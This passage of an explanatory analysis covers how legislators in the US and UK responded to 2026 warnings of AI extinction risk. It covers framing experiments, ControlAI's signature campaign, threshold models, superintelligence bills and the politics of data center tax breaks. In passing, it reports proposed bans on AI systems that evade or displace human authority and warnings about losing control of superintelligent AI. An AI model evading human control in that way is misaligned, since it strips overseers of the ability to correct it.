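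The House then left early and did not plan to return until after the midterms, NPR's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) reported on September 18. Several Democrats had wanted a special committee on AI, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The coverage had quickly changed what members talked about, which was easy for them to do, but it affected the House's schedule much less because party leaders control it.

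### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Nobody can know what Congress would have done in September without Coxon's post. To test more cleanly what gets legislators' attention, researchers have to randomize who hears which message.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a December webinar on AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Each kind of email had two versions, one framed around technological and economic competition and the other around ethics. The competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of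 a facial recognition error.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in an office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Relative to the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%. The difference was small, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better.

In both parties, the ethics frame drew as much engagement as the competition frame. That surprised Schiff and Schiff because so much official discussion presents AI as a tool of innovation. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

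The experiment measured clicks, which indicate attention but not how a legislator will vote. Some clicks may have come from aides, and a legislator may attend a webinar on bias and still oppose every bill about it. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT's release, when most offices had heard little about AI and had no public position to defend.

COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46% of about 3,000 state legislators opened none of the five science emails researchers sent them in the summer of 2020. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials of emails about substance use. Its title is consistent with the finding about stories, but the researchers had already identified the recipients as champions of the subject.

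### Do the public's concerns reach Congress?

Legislators also hear what people say in public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared posts about AI on Twitter, now X, with *New York Times* articles about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify frames about innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. One message can contain several frames.

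| Source | Number | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by the public | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article has more room for keywords than a tweet. The comparison between the public and Congress is fairer because both posted to the same site, and members of Congress talked about ethics much more often.

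Schiff then tested whether one group's attention predicted another's. When the public's posts about AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual weekly variation), members of Congress posted about 22% more than their average of 6.7 messages a week. A one-standard-deviation rise in *Times* coverage went with 13% more posts by members of Congress. Congress's posts appeared to have little effect on the public's, at about 2%.

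The public's effect on Congress was 20% for the innovation frame alone. The effects for the ethics frame (13%) and the competition frame (4%) were not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public may influence Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics, where advocates of public participation had most expected it.

The finding on ethics is less certain than the one on innovation. Members posted only about two messages a week on ethics, so a real effect would be hard to detect, and 13% is not very far from 20%. People who use the #AI hashtag also differ from voters in general, and probably include many who work in technology. Schiff also warns that an outside event could prompt both groups to post in the same week.

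Members' use of the competition frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter of their AI posts over the three years, and there was no sign that the public was leading them. Schiff suggests that they may be listening to military and foreign policy experts on this subject. Even when a concern reaches Congress, it may change policy only a little. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had won remarkable attention, but the government added their ideas to a strategy still built around economic and geopolitical goals.

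### How frames affect the public

Experiments can directly measure how a frame affects the public. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested two short texts about AI and the environment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. One text said that AI saves energy, and the other said that it uses as much electricity as whole countries. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read neither text.

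Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The favorable text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavorable one lowered it by 29.4. But the unfavorable text raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points, also on a 200-point scale, and the favorable text's effect on regulation was not statistically significant. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

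The favorable text had a larger effect on one policy, raising support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. That text had praised AI's use in making buildings more efficient, so it came close to promoting the subsidized technology directly. Because the texts contained facts that many participants may not have known, some of the change was probably persuasion rather than framing. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

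People may be less easily swayed when they hear both sides. Before asking respondents in seven countries to choose between the proposals described earlier, Lundgren and Tallberg gave them a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by similar margins in all three settings. They wanted governments rather than companies in charge of AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace.

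Researchers and activists have argued most about the extinction frame. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening text about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

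The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would support the critics, but the result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, and every group in it thought present harms more likely than extinction.

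Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that people can worry about AI's extinction risk and its immediate harms at the same time. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where critics have a stronger case that extinction warnings distract from those harms, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, whereas study participants can rate every danger as serious. In September 2026, though, the extinction warnings did not push electricity costs aside, since the measure with the best chance of passing was about electricity bills.

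Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, argued in November 2025 that messages about extinction had not moved people to sustained action. They found that people responded more to harms closer to their own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Ten months later, Coxon's post reached a very large audience. Nate Soares, a longtime campaigner against superintelligence, told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now," and his book sold more copies in one day than it usually did in a week.

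Coxon had just given up a job to deliver the warning, which may have made it more credible than a campaign advertisement with the same words. But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing about sustained mobilization, and the November election did not show whether the post led to any. More than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but the question did not separate fear of extinction from worries about jobs or electricity bills.

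### Does the press exaggerate the danger?

Some politicians and industry allies complain that the press exaggerates the risks of AI. Content analysis, in which researchers systematically code what news stories contain, offers some evidence.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same search results but were mainly about something else. Two language models extracted the moral of each story, such as a warning about greed, and judged whether its tone was negative.

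North American stories about AI stressed skepticism, risk, exploitation and bias more than stories elsewhere did, and progress, prosperity and cooperation less. An estimated 33.1% of them were negative, compared with 40.8% of the comparison stories from North America and less than 15% of stories about AI in the other regions. North America also used cautionary morals more than the other regions, but the gap fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

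The analysis attributes North American caution about AI largely to a general habit of negative reporting. Its adjustment for that habit may remove too much, however. A story about a chatbot that harmed a child is negative because of what the chatbot did, so some of what the analysis attributes to tone may be concern about AI itself. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which morals were most common, although human raters found most of their keywords relevant.

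For a legislator, the subject of AI coverage may matter more than its average tone. In the North American sample, stories about politics were the most negative, followed by those on media, entertainment and law. Stories on healthcare, computer chips and finance were generally more positive. A legislator who mostly reads political news would therefore get a more negative picture of AI than a donor who mostly reads the business pages.

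The articles all predate the coverage of September 2026, when the complaint became loudest. Whether that coverage exaggerated the danger depends on how large the danger is, which experts disagree about. The Journal reported that few in the industry believe AI will cause human extinction, and that some who think it possible consider it unlikely. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction at 5%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Many readers would find even 5% alarming, so accurate reporting of researchers' estimates can frighten people.

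A narrower accusation is that campaigners staged the story. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a critical account on a conservative site, relays a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement was trying to book an interview for Coxon on September 9. That day Coxon told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. He later acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

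The email is dated the day after the post, so it is evidence that Coxon had help with publicity, not that anyone else wrote the warning or prompted the resignation. Coxon told the Journal that nobody could manufacture such a response. He is probably right about the size of the response, though the firm may have helped keep the story on television.

### Does the press repeat company promises?

The opposite complaint is that reporters pass on what AI companies want the public to hear. Older content analyses that Piper and Pearman review give this some support, finding that before chatbots became popular, coverage of AI focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on regulation or ethics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study that found *New York Times* coverage growing more critical over the three decades to 2016, so the complaint fits earlier years better than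 recent ones.

Company executives can shape a story by being its main experts. Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* (2023) criticized reports that called executives "industry experts" who were helping Congress, without discussing what their companies stood to gain. It also objected to headlines that blamed Congress's slowness on the subject's difficulty, because European lawmakers faced the same difficulty and were already writing a law. That framing suits legislators, who would rather seem overwhelmed than unwilling to act. But Truthdig chose its examples to make a case and did not count how often such reports appear.

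The two complaints overlap when the companies raise the alarm. A warning that a product could end civilization also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when the warnings spread in September, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might want to slow down because of their heavy spending rather than for safety. If so, reporters who presented the executives' calls for restraint purely as safety warnings were passing on a company message. The theory fits the executives better than Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

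## The cost of speaking publicly about extinction risk

Politicians who back or obstruct AI risk blame for what may happen later. Those who say publicly that AI could wipe out humanity risk immediately seeming foolish or extreme to colleagues and journalists, however AI turns out. In the 1970s the Chicago columnist Mike Royko nicknamed California governor Jerry Brown "Governor Moonbeam," and the name stuck partly because Brown wanted the state to have its own communications satellite. Satellites soon became ordinary and Royko disowned the nickname, but newspapers were still using it when Brown became governor again in 2011.

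Blame for harm comes mostly from voters, who must first connect an outcome to a politician's decision. A speech about extinction risk is directly attributable to the politician, and the people who work around the politician are the first to judge it. Voters may be more tolerant than these people. Most voters in Politico's poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet a legislator who agrees may still hesitate to say so in a committee room. Even Rishi Sunak, who made AI safety a personal cause as British prime minister, hedged in an October 2023 speech. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI, then added that he did not want to be alarmist and that people need not lose sleep over it.

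Extinction warnings are also unusually hard to vindicate. A politician who warns of a flood gets some credit if it comes, but no voters would survive extinction to credit the politician who warned of it. Only a smaller accident could make that politician look wise, and they have to accept ridicule until then.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in the same units as the earlier one. Suppose mockery lowers a politician's support by 0.3 now. There is a 5% chance of an accident that confirms the warning, half of voters would remember who gave it, and gratitude would add 8 to the politician's support if all voters remembered. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.2, so a politician who cares only about reputation keeps quiet. If mockery lowered support by only 0.1, the same politician would speak, although the danger would be the same.

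### A statement with the word "extinction" in it

The fullest record of the reputational risk to politicians who speak publicly about extinction comes from campaigners who were trying to persuade them to do so. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each one to support a short public statement. The first of its three paragraphs says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, a reference to the experts' statement of 2023. The second says that specialized AI is useful but that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. The third asks Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

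Before ControlAI began its campaign, its staff showed the text of the statement to several MPs and parliamentary aides, who all gave the same advice: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* to having sometimes believed them. The advice was reasonable at the time. An assessment of the campaign, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user lgonza and a co-writer, found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had already signed a statement about extinction from AI, Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act.

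Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. About one in three of the lawmakers briefed by May 2025 had signed, and by February 2026 the total number of signatories had passed 100.

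*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, May 2025) explains why the campaign counted signatures and ignored compliments. Parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. García Martínez also estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes."

The same post advises campaigners never to assert the extinction risk on their own authority, because listeners will ask how AI could end humanity and the campaigner will then have to prove it. García Martínez instead showed people the list of signatories to the 2023 statement, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians can point to the same list when a journalist calls. When some people objected that the executives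 were exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez replied that scientists without such a stake, and employees who had given up equity, were saying the same thing.

### Why the first signatures were the hardest

García Martínez describes three stages of growth in the number of supporters. The first few took the most work to recruit, because nobody else had signed and they saw a larger risk in taking a stance. The total then rose steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that it rose faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list.

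*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes a model that could explain why a politician might wait for others to speak about extinction risk first. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Similarly, each parliamentarian who signs a public statement on extinction risk makes it a little harder to dismiss the signers as cranks.

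Suppose ten legislators will each sign a statement only once a certain number of colleagues have signed, and that their thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one legislator at each number. The legislator with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the legislator with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the legislator with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

If the second legislator's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first legislator still signs, but everyone else now needs to see at least two signers and sees only one. Support stops at one, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and nobody's opinion of AI need have changed. A journalist comparing the two groups would probably conclude that the first was deeply worried about AI and that only one member of the second was.

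A campaigner can get the second group signing again by persuading one person. If one of the two legislators with threshold 2 signs after a good briefing, the other follows, and then the rest sign in turn. Early signatures can therefore be worth much more effort than later ones.

Before anyone had signed, nine of the ten legislators in the first group would have said truthfully that they would not sign. Advisers who asked around would have heard almost only refusals, and their forecast of the total would still have been wrong.

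However, the chain of ten grows by one signature at a time, so it does not explain why ControlAI's growth sped up. Growth speeds up only if many people have similar thresholds. If four legislators had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other six each had a threshold of 4, the first four would sign one by one and the other six would then sign together. The model also counts all colleagues equally, whereas a Conservative may care mainly about what other Conservatives do. Granovetter allowed for this by letting friends' choices count for more than strangers'.

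### Does the record fit the model?

The campaign's figures allow a rough check. The first total below is an estimate, calculated as a third of the about 70 lawmakers briefed by then.

| Date | Signers | Average growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 3 a month since September 2024 |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 a month |
| Early May 2026 | 125 | 5 a month |

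The jump in the second half of 2025 fits the model, since García Martínez was giving briefings at about the same pace as before. The share of people who signed after a meeting also rose, from about one in three to 48.5% by May 2026. That rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, and there seem to have been many. lgonza counts a little over 160 meetings. Even if all of them were first briefings, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures, which leaves some 47 unexplained unless many meetings included several parliamentarians. People who signed without a briefing presumably learned of the statement some other way, and a colleague is one likely source.

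But other things changed too. García Martínez had spent a year improving the pitch. The technology was advancing visibly, and fake sexual images had made its harms concrete to MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, though according to the assessment these led to only 5 to 10 signatures. A colleague's signature can also serve as evidence. An MP who knows nothing about neural networks may assume that a sensible friend has looked into the matter, and sign out of belief while fearing ridicule as much as before. The campaign's figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

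Growth then slowed, though García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster." In a PoliticsHome article about the bill described below, Sobel, a Labour MP, still gave the number of supporters as "over 125." The campaign had by then turned toward arguing for a ban, so its staff may have put less effort into collecting signatures. Or it may have reached a gap like the one in the second group of ten. Ministers, who must support government policy in public, can hardly sign however many others have, and backbenchers who hope to become ministers may wait until a great many have signed.

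### What a signature is worth

García Martínez works for the campaign, and the evidence about who hesitated, and why, comes from private meetings that nobody else can check. García Martínez also began by looking for members with an interest in AI, and parliamentarians who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are already more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. The rate across Parliament would therefore be lower than the one in three among those who took the meeting.

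Of the 125 signers in May 2026, 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures and 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Members of the Lords are unelected, so voters can't remove them for signing. Colleagues can still ridicule them, so their signatures are some evidence of how much ridicule deters politicians, but many have finished their careers and no longer need promotion.

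The wording of the statement also limits the risk of signing it. It attributes the fear of extinction to experts, so signers can defend it without making a prediction themselves. Its only demand is that the government keep a promise it had already made, which a Labour MP can support without attacking the party. The signatures are good evidence that 125 politicians would sign a statement that mentions extinction, but poor evidence that they expect it or want a ban.

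The assessment by lgonza is more favorable. It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, with about 94 a year and roughly three full-time staff on the work. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, with well-connected founders and existing public support. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year.

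The assessment is not independent. It was written by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The post discloses both facts. A larger problem is that the totals count different kinds of politician, and the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year. That is well under half the pace of the People's Pledge and the same as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 MPs in about five and a half years. Matching Zero Hour is still impressive, because most MPs had never considered ControlAI's subject, whereas Parliament had passed a climate law long before Zero Hour started.

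The paper concedes that signatures are not policy and that some signers might have reached the same view anyway. It is less cautious when it concludes that ControlAI must have been the main cause, on the grounds that British parliamentarians spoke out and those elsewhere did not. But Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the first government institute to test advanced models, which gave its politicians other reasons to take the subject seriously.

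### The British superintelligence bill

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate and named extinction among the risks from which the government should protect humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers about an international moratorium and began by thanking the lobbying group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This suggests that he did not fear the association would harm his reputation.

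In March, Alex Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs went further, proposing an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. On September 8 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the bill for that day.

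According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security by displacing or evading human authorities. It would also restrict work leading to such systems, create criminal offenses punishable by prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control."

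The bill's title and its legal test are about security, a subject on which few MPs fear looking foolish. Sobel's speech also leaned towards security, warning of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and saying that Britain needed to "take back control," the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Legal drafting may explain some of this emphasis, since a court can assess damage to national security more easily than a chance of extinction.

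Such bills rarely become law, and the government said at once that it would not support this one, though it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled its next debate for November 13. Sobel could therefore take a radical position with little risk of having to make it work. Even so, introducing a bill associates one MP with an idea much more closely than joining a list of 125 does. The bill also came too early to be a reaction to the public alarm that September, because Sobel presented it on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

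The letter asking Andy Burnham to support the bill followed on September 11, when the subject was already widely covered in the news. Stan reports that its signers included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Such people make a cause more respectable, and most of them no longer expect promotion. Just over 70 people signed the letter, compared with 125 for the milder statement. Some supporters may not have had time to sign, but a ban is also a much bigger commitment.

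Darren Jones, another Labour MP, spoke up in a less risky way. He published an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene, and argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine, according to Mondaq. A politician who takes this position won't look gullible if the warnings prove false.

### Ridicule, and Ossoff's answer to it

In the United States, President Donald Trump ridiculed people who say AI will destroy the world. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that they were the same people who had said it of climate change. "That HOAX never worked out for them," he added, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump*. Some of the press coverage was mocking too. Solender's report on Congress that month had "panic" in its headline, and Wimbish and Dayen, who write from the left, described congressional Democrats as "in Hysterics."

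Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia seven weeks from an election, went on television the evening of Trump's post. He called for AI executives to testify to Congress immediately and for inspectors to visit their labs. He also called Trump "compromised" because the president's eldest son is a partner in a firm that invests in AI. This moved the argument from whether the danger was real to why the president was denying it. Mockery from an unpopular Republican president may even help a Democrat.

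Ossoff raised extinction again on November 3, in his victory speech in Atlanta. He said that the "titans of Silicon Valley" were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that the AI they were creating "risks human extinction," according to the text he published in *History* (Ossoff 2026). As in the ControlAI statement, he attributed the warning to the industry. He also made it part of his larger complaint about rich people who look after themselves, so listeners who doubt that AI is dangerous can still resent the bunkers.

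Other Democrats who won that night kept to more familiar subjects. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sherrod Brown saying "I do not work for data centers," and reports that Maura Healey of Massachusetts spoke of protecting jobs and JB Pritzker boasted of the toughest AI regulations in the country. Mark Warner of Virginia referred to AI safety and a "dark side," but the passage Hendrix quotes does not mention extinction.

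Ossoff's 59% to 41% victory in a state that Trump had carried in 2024 shows that a senator can say such things and win, but not that the warning helped. The Nation's *Jon Ossoff Showed Democrats How to Channel Voters' Anger About Corruption* credits his attacks on corruption and the cost of living, and does not discuss the remark about extinction, which was one sentence in a speech mainly about other things. A victory speech is also about the safest time for a senator to say something unusual, because the next election is six years away. His September interview is better evidence that such warnings had become less politically damaging, because when he gave it commentators had long considered him the most vulnerable senator seeking reelection.

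Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence, has directly answered accusations of extremism. On December 2 he wrote "Call me a radical" before saying that humans must keep control of the planet. In the Senate the same day, he said that critics who call him and the experts "alarmists" are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders has spent decades as a self-described socialist in a Senate with no others, so another accusation of extremism does him little harm. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member from Arizona with a much shorter career, also demanded a ban in November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

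Ridicule may matter more for Republicans, who depend on Trump's endorsement in primaries. Some have still spoken out. Ted Cruz took Coxon's warning seriously, and by mid-September Vice President JD Vance, who had belittled safety worries the year before, was telling AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." The quotation comes from Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti founded ControlAI and has good reason to make support look broad, but the remark is striking for a vice president whose administration opposed most limits on AI.

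Sobel, Ossoff and Sanders spoke up without any obvious damage to their careers, but their cases are a poor measure of the cost because politicians who expect ridicule can avoid it by keeping quiet. Most members of Congress who called for urgent action in the days after Coxon's post were Democrats, and they did so before Trump wrote about a hoax, so his post cannot explain why so few Republicans joined them. Comparing what Republican members said about extinction before and after September 14 would be a fairer test of whether the president's mockery silenced anyone.

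## Public money for AI: tax breaks, data centers and research

Politicians find it harder to disown public spending on AI than a warning about extinction, which they can attribute to scientists, soften later or stop repeating. When a legislature exempts data centers from sales tax, the roll call shows who voted for the exemption, contracts name the companies that use it, and residents can see the building. This makes it unusually easy for voters to trace a data center to the politicians who supported it.

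Other kinds of support for AI are harder to trace. The table ranks four of them.

| Support | Who decides | Recipient and site | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning and permits | Local council, usually by recorded vote; agency staff for environmental permits | One company, one site | Very high for local officials |
| Tax breaks | Legislature, by recorded vote | Named companies, many sites | High |
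| Government AI contracts | Agency officials | Named company, rarely a local site | Moderate |
| Research grants | Funding agency, on reviewers' advice | Universities that few voters connect with AI | Low |

The ranking depends on the office. A rezoning vote exposes a city commissioner completely and a US senator hardly at all.

A tax break can also become politically riskier long after the vote. Ohio exempts data center equipment from sales tax, so the cost rises as companies spend more on servers, without another vote. In 2024 the state projected that the exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The actual cost was $1.6 billion, according to the nonprofit news outlet Signal Ohio. Assuming a full exemption from Ohio's 5.75% sales tax, the projection implied purchases of about $2.4 billion, and the actual cost implied about $28 billion.

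Opponents can attack a politician for an old vote even if a tax break was a minor part of the bill. In August 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, ran an ad accusing her opponent, Derek Merrin, of voting for more than $2 billion in tax breaks for data center operators. Merrin had voted for the 2017 state budget, which included dozens of other provisions and slightly relaxed the investment requirement for the tax break, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026). He could hardly have foreseen the cost. Kaptur won by about five points, but she had held the seat since 1983, so the ad may not have mattered.

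### Jon Husted and the deciding vote

After the midterms, the president of the League of Conservation Voters told Nazzaro and Frazin that Republicans had lost Senator Jon Husted's Ohio seat because he had voted for "massive tax giveaways" to data center developers. But Husted never had a vote on the original state tax exemption, which Ohio adopted while John Kasich was governor and Husted was secretary of state (2011 to 2019). As lieutenant governor from 2019, Husted did promote the exemption, cut ribbons at new sites and issue press releases praising them, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* (2026).

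The critics probably mean Husted's vote in July 2025 for the Republicans' big tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of machinery at once. American Journal News' *Husted took $630K from data center interests*, a hostile account in a partisan outlet, says the law greatly expanded federal tax incentives for data centers. The Senate split 50–50 and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie, so the bill would have failed without Husted's vote.

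A year later, the Office of Sen. Jon Husted called his vote the deciding one in *Husted commemorates one year of Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026). The press release praised the law's benefits for tipped workers, people who work overtime and small business owners, and did not mention data centers. But when a senator takes credit for passing a whole law, an opponent can more easily blame the senator for its less popular parts.

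Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, began attacking Husted over data centers in July 2026. Brown had hesitated because the construction unions that support Democrats also build data centers. He had also supported a data center project near Columbus in 2015. Husted reversed his position the same month, saying that Ohio should stop awarding the tax breaks and that the companies had "earned that backlash," according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026). The political scientist David Cohen told WVXU that the reversal would not help Husted, comparing him to someone sprayed by a skunk who still smells no matter how many showers he takes.

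On August 19 Axios published a memo in which the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, warned AI companies about the Ohio Senate race. "More than any other thing in this race," the committee wrote, data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," as quoted in ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) adds that the committee told the companies it was up to them to explain who benefits from a data center and who pays. The committee had a reason to blame its supporters' industry for a weak campaign, since the alternative was to blame its own senator or its own president. Its pessimism about the race was real, though, and public polls were even worse for Husted. The memo called the race a dead heat, while Fox News had Brown ahead by eight points.

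Husted had already introduced a bill in July that was meant to make data centers pay for the electricity costs they cause, but it required only that state regulators consider new federal standards. The House later passed it 417–3, with almost all Democrats in favor, but it won only 57 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign*. Republican senator Thom Tillis conceded that the bill did little but said it "probably would help" Husted's reelection. Most Senate Democrats preferred to deny a vulnerable Republican the credit, although four, including Jon Ossoff, voted for it.

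Brown won by 4.8 points in a state that Trump carried by 11 in 2024. Data centers cannot explain most of that swing, because other Ohio Republicans also did far worse than Trump. The table gives unofficial margins from The Village Reporter's *Current Unofficial Results From The November 3 General Election*, with about 98% of the expected vote counted.

| Ohio race | Republican | Margin in points |
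|---|---|---|
| Governor | Vivek Ramaswamy | −7.9 |
| US Senate | Jon Husted | −4.8 |
| Secretary of state | Robert Sprague | −3.5 |
| Treasurer | Jay Edwards | −1.2 |
| Attorney general | Keith Faber | −0.6 |
| Auditor | Frank LaRose | +1.6 |

Husted did about four points worse than the average of the four Republicans listed below him. That gap is roughly the most that data centers could have hurt him in particular, though they may also have hurt the whole party. It is nearly as large as his losing margin, so the issue could have been decisive.

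But Husted had problems that those four did not share. The utility FirstEnergy, at the center of Ohio's largest corruption scandal, had given his political operation $1 million, though prosecutors never charged him. He had also accepted donations from Les Wexner, a former associate of Jeffrey Epstein. Mother Jones' *Sherrod Brown reclaims Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) describes both and cites a poll in which a quarter of Ohio voters thought Brown was already the incumbent. Nobody can tell how much of the four points each of these causes explains.

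Exit polls also don't show that a summer of ads about AI and data centers made the issue more important to Ohio voters. Cato Institute (2026) reports that 55% of them called it a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, against 56% nationally.

### Greg Abbott's reversal

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, another Republican, had much more power to act on a change of mind. In November 2025 he joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment in three data center campuses and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development," according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026).

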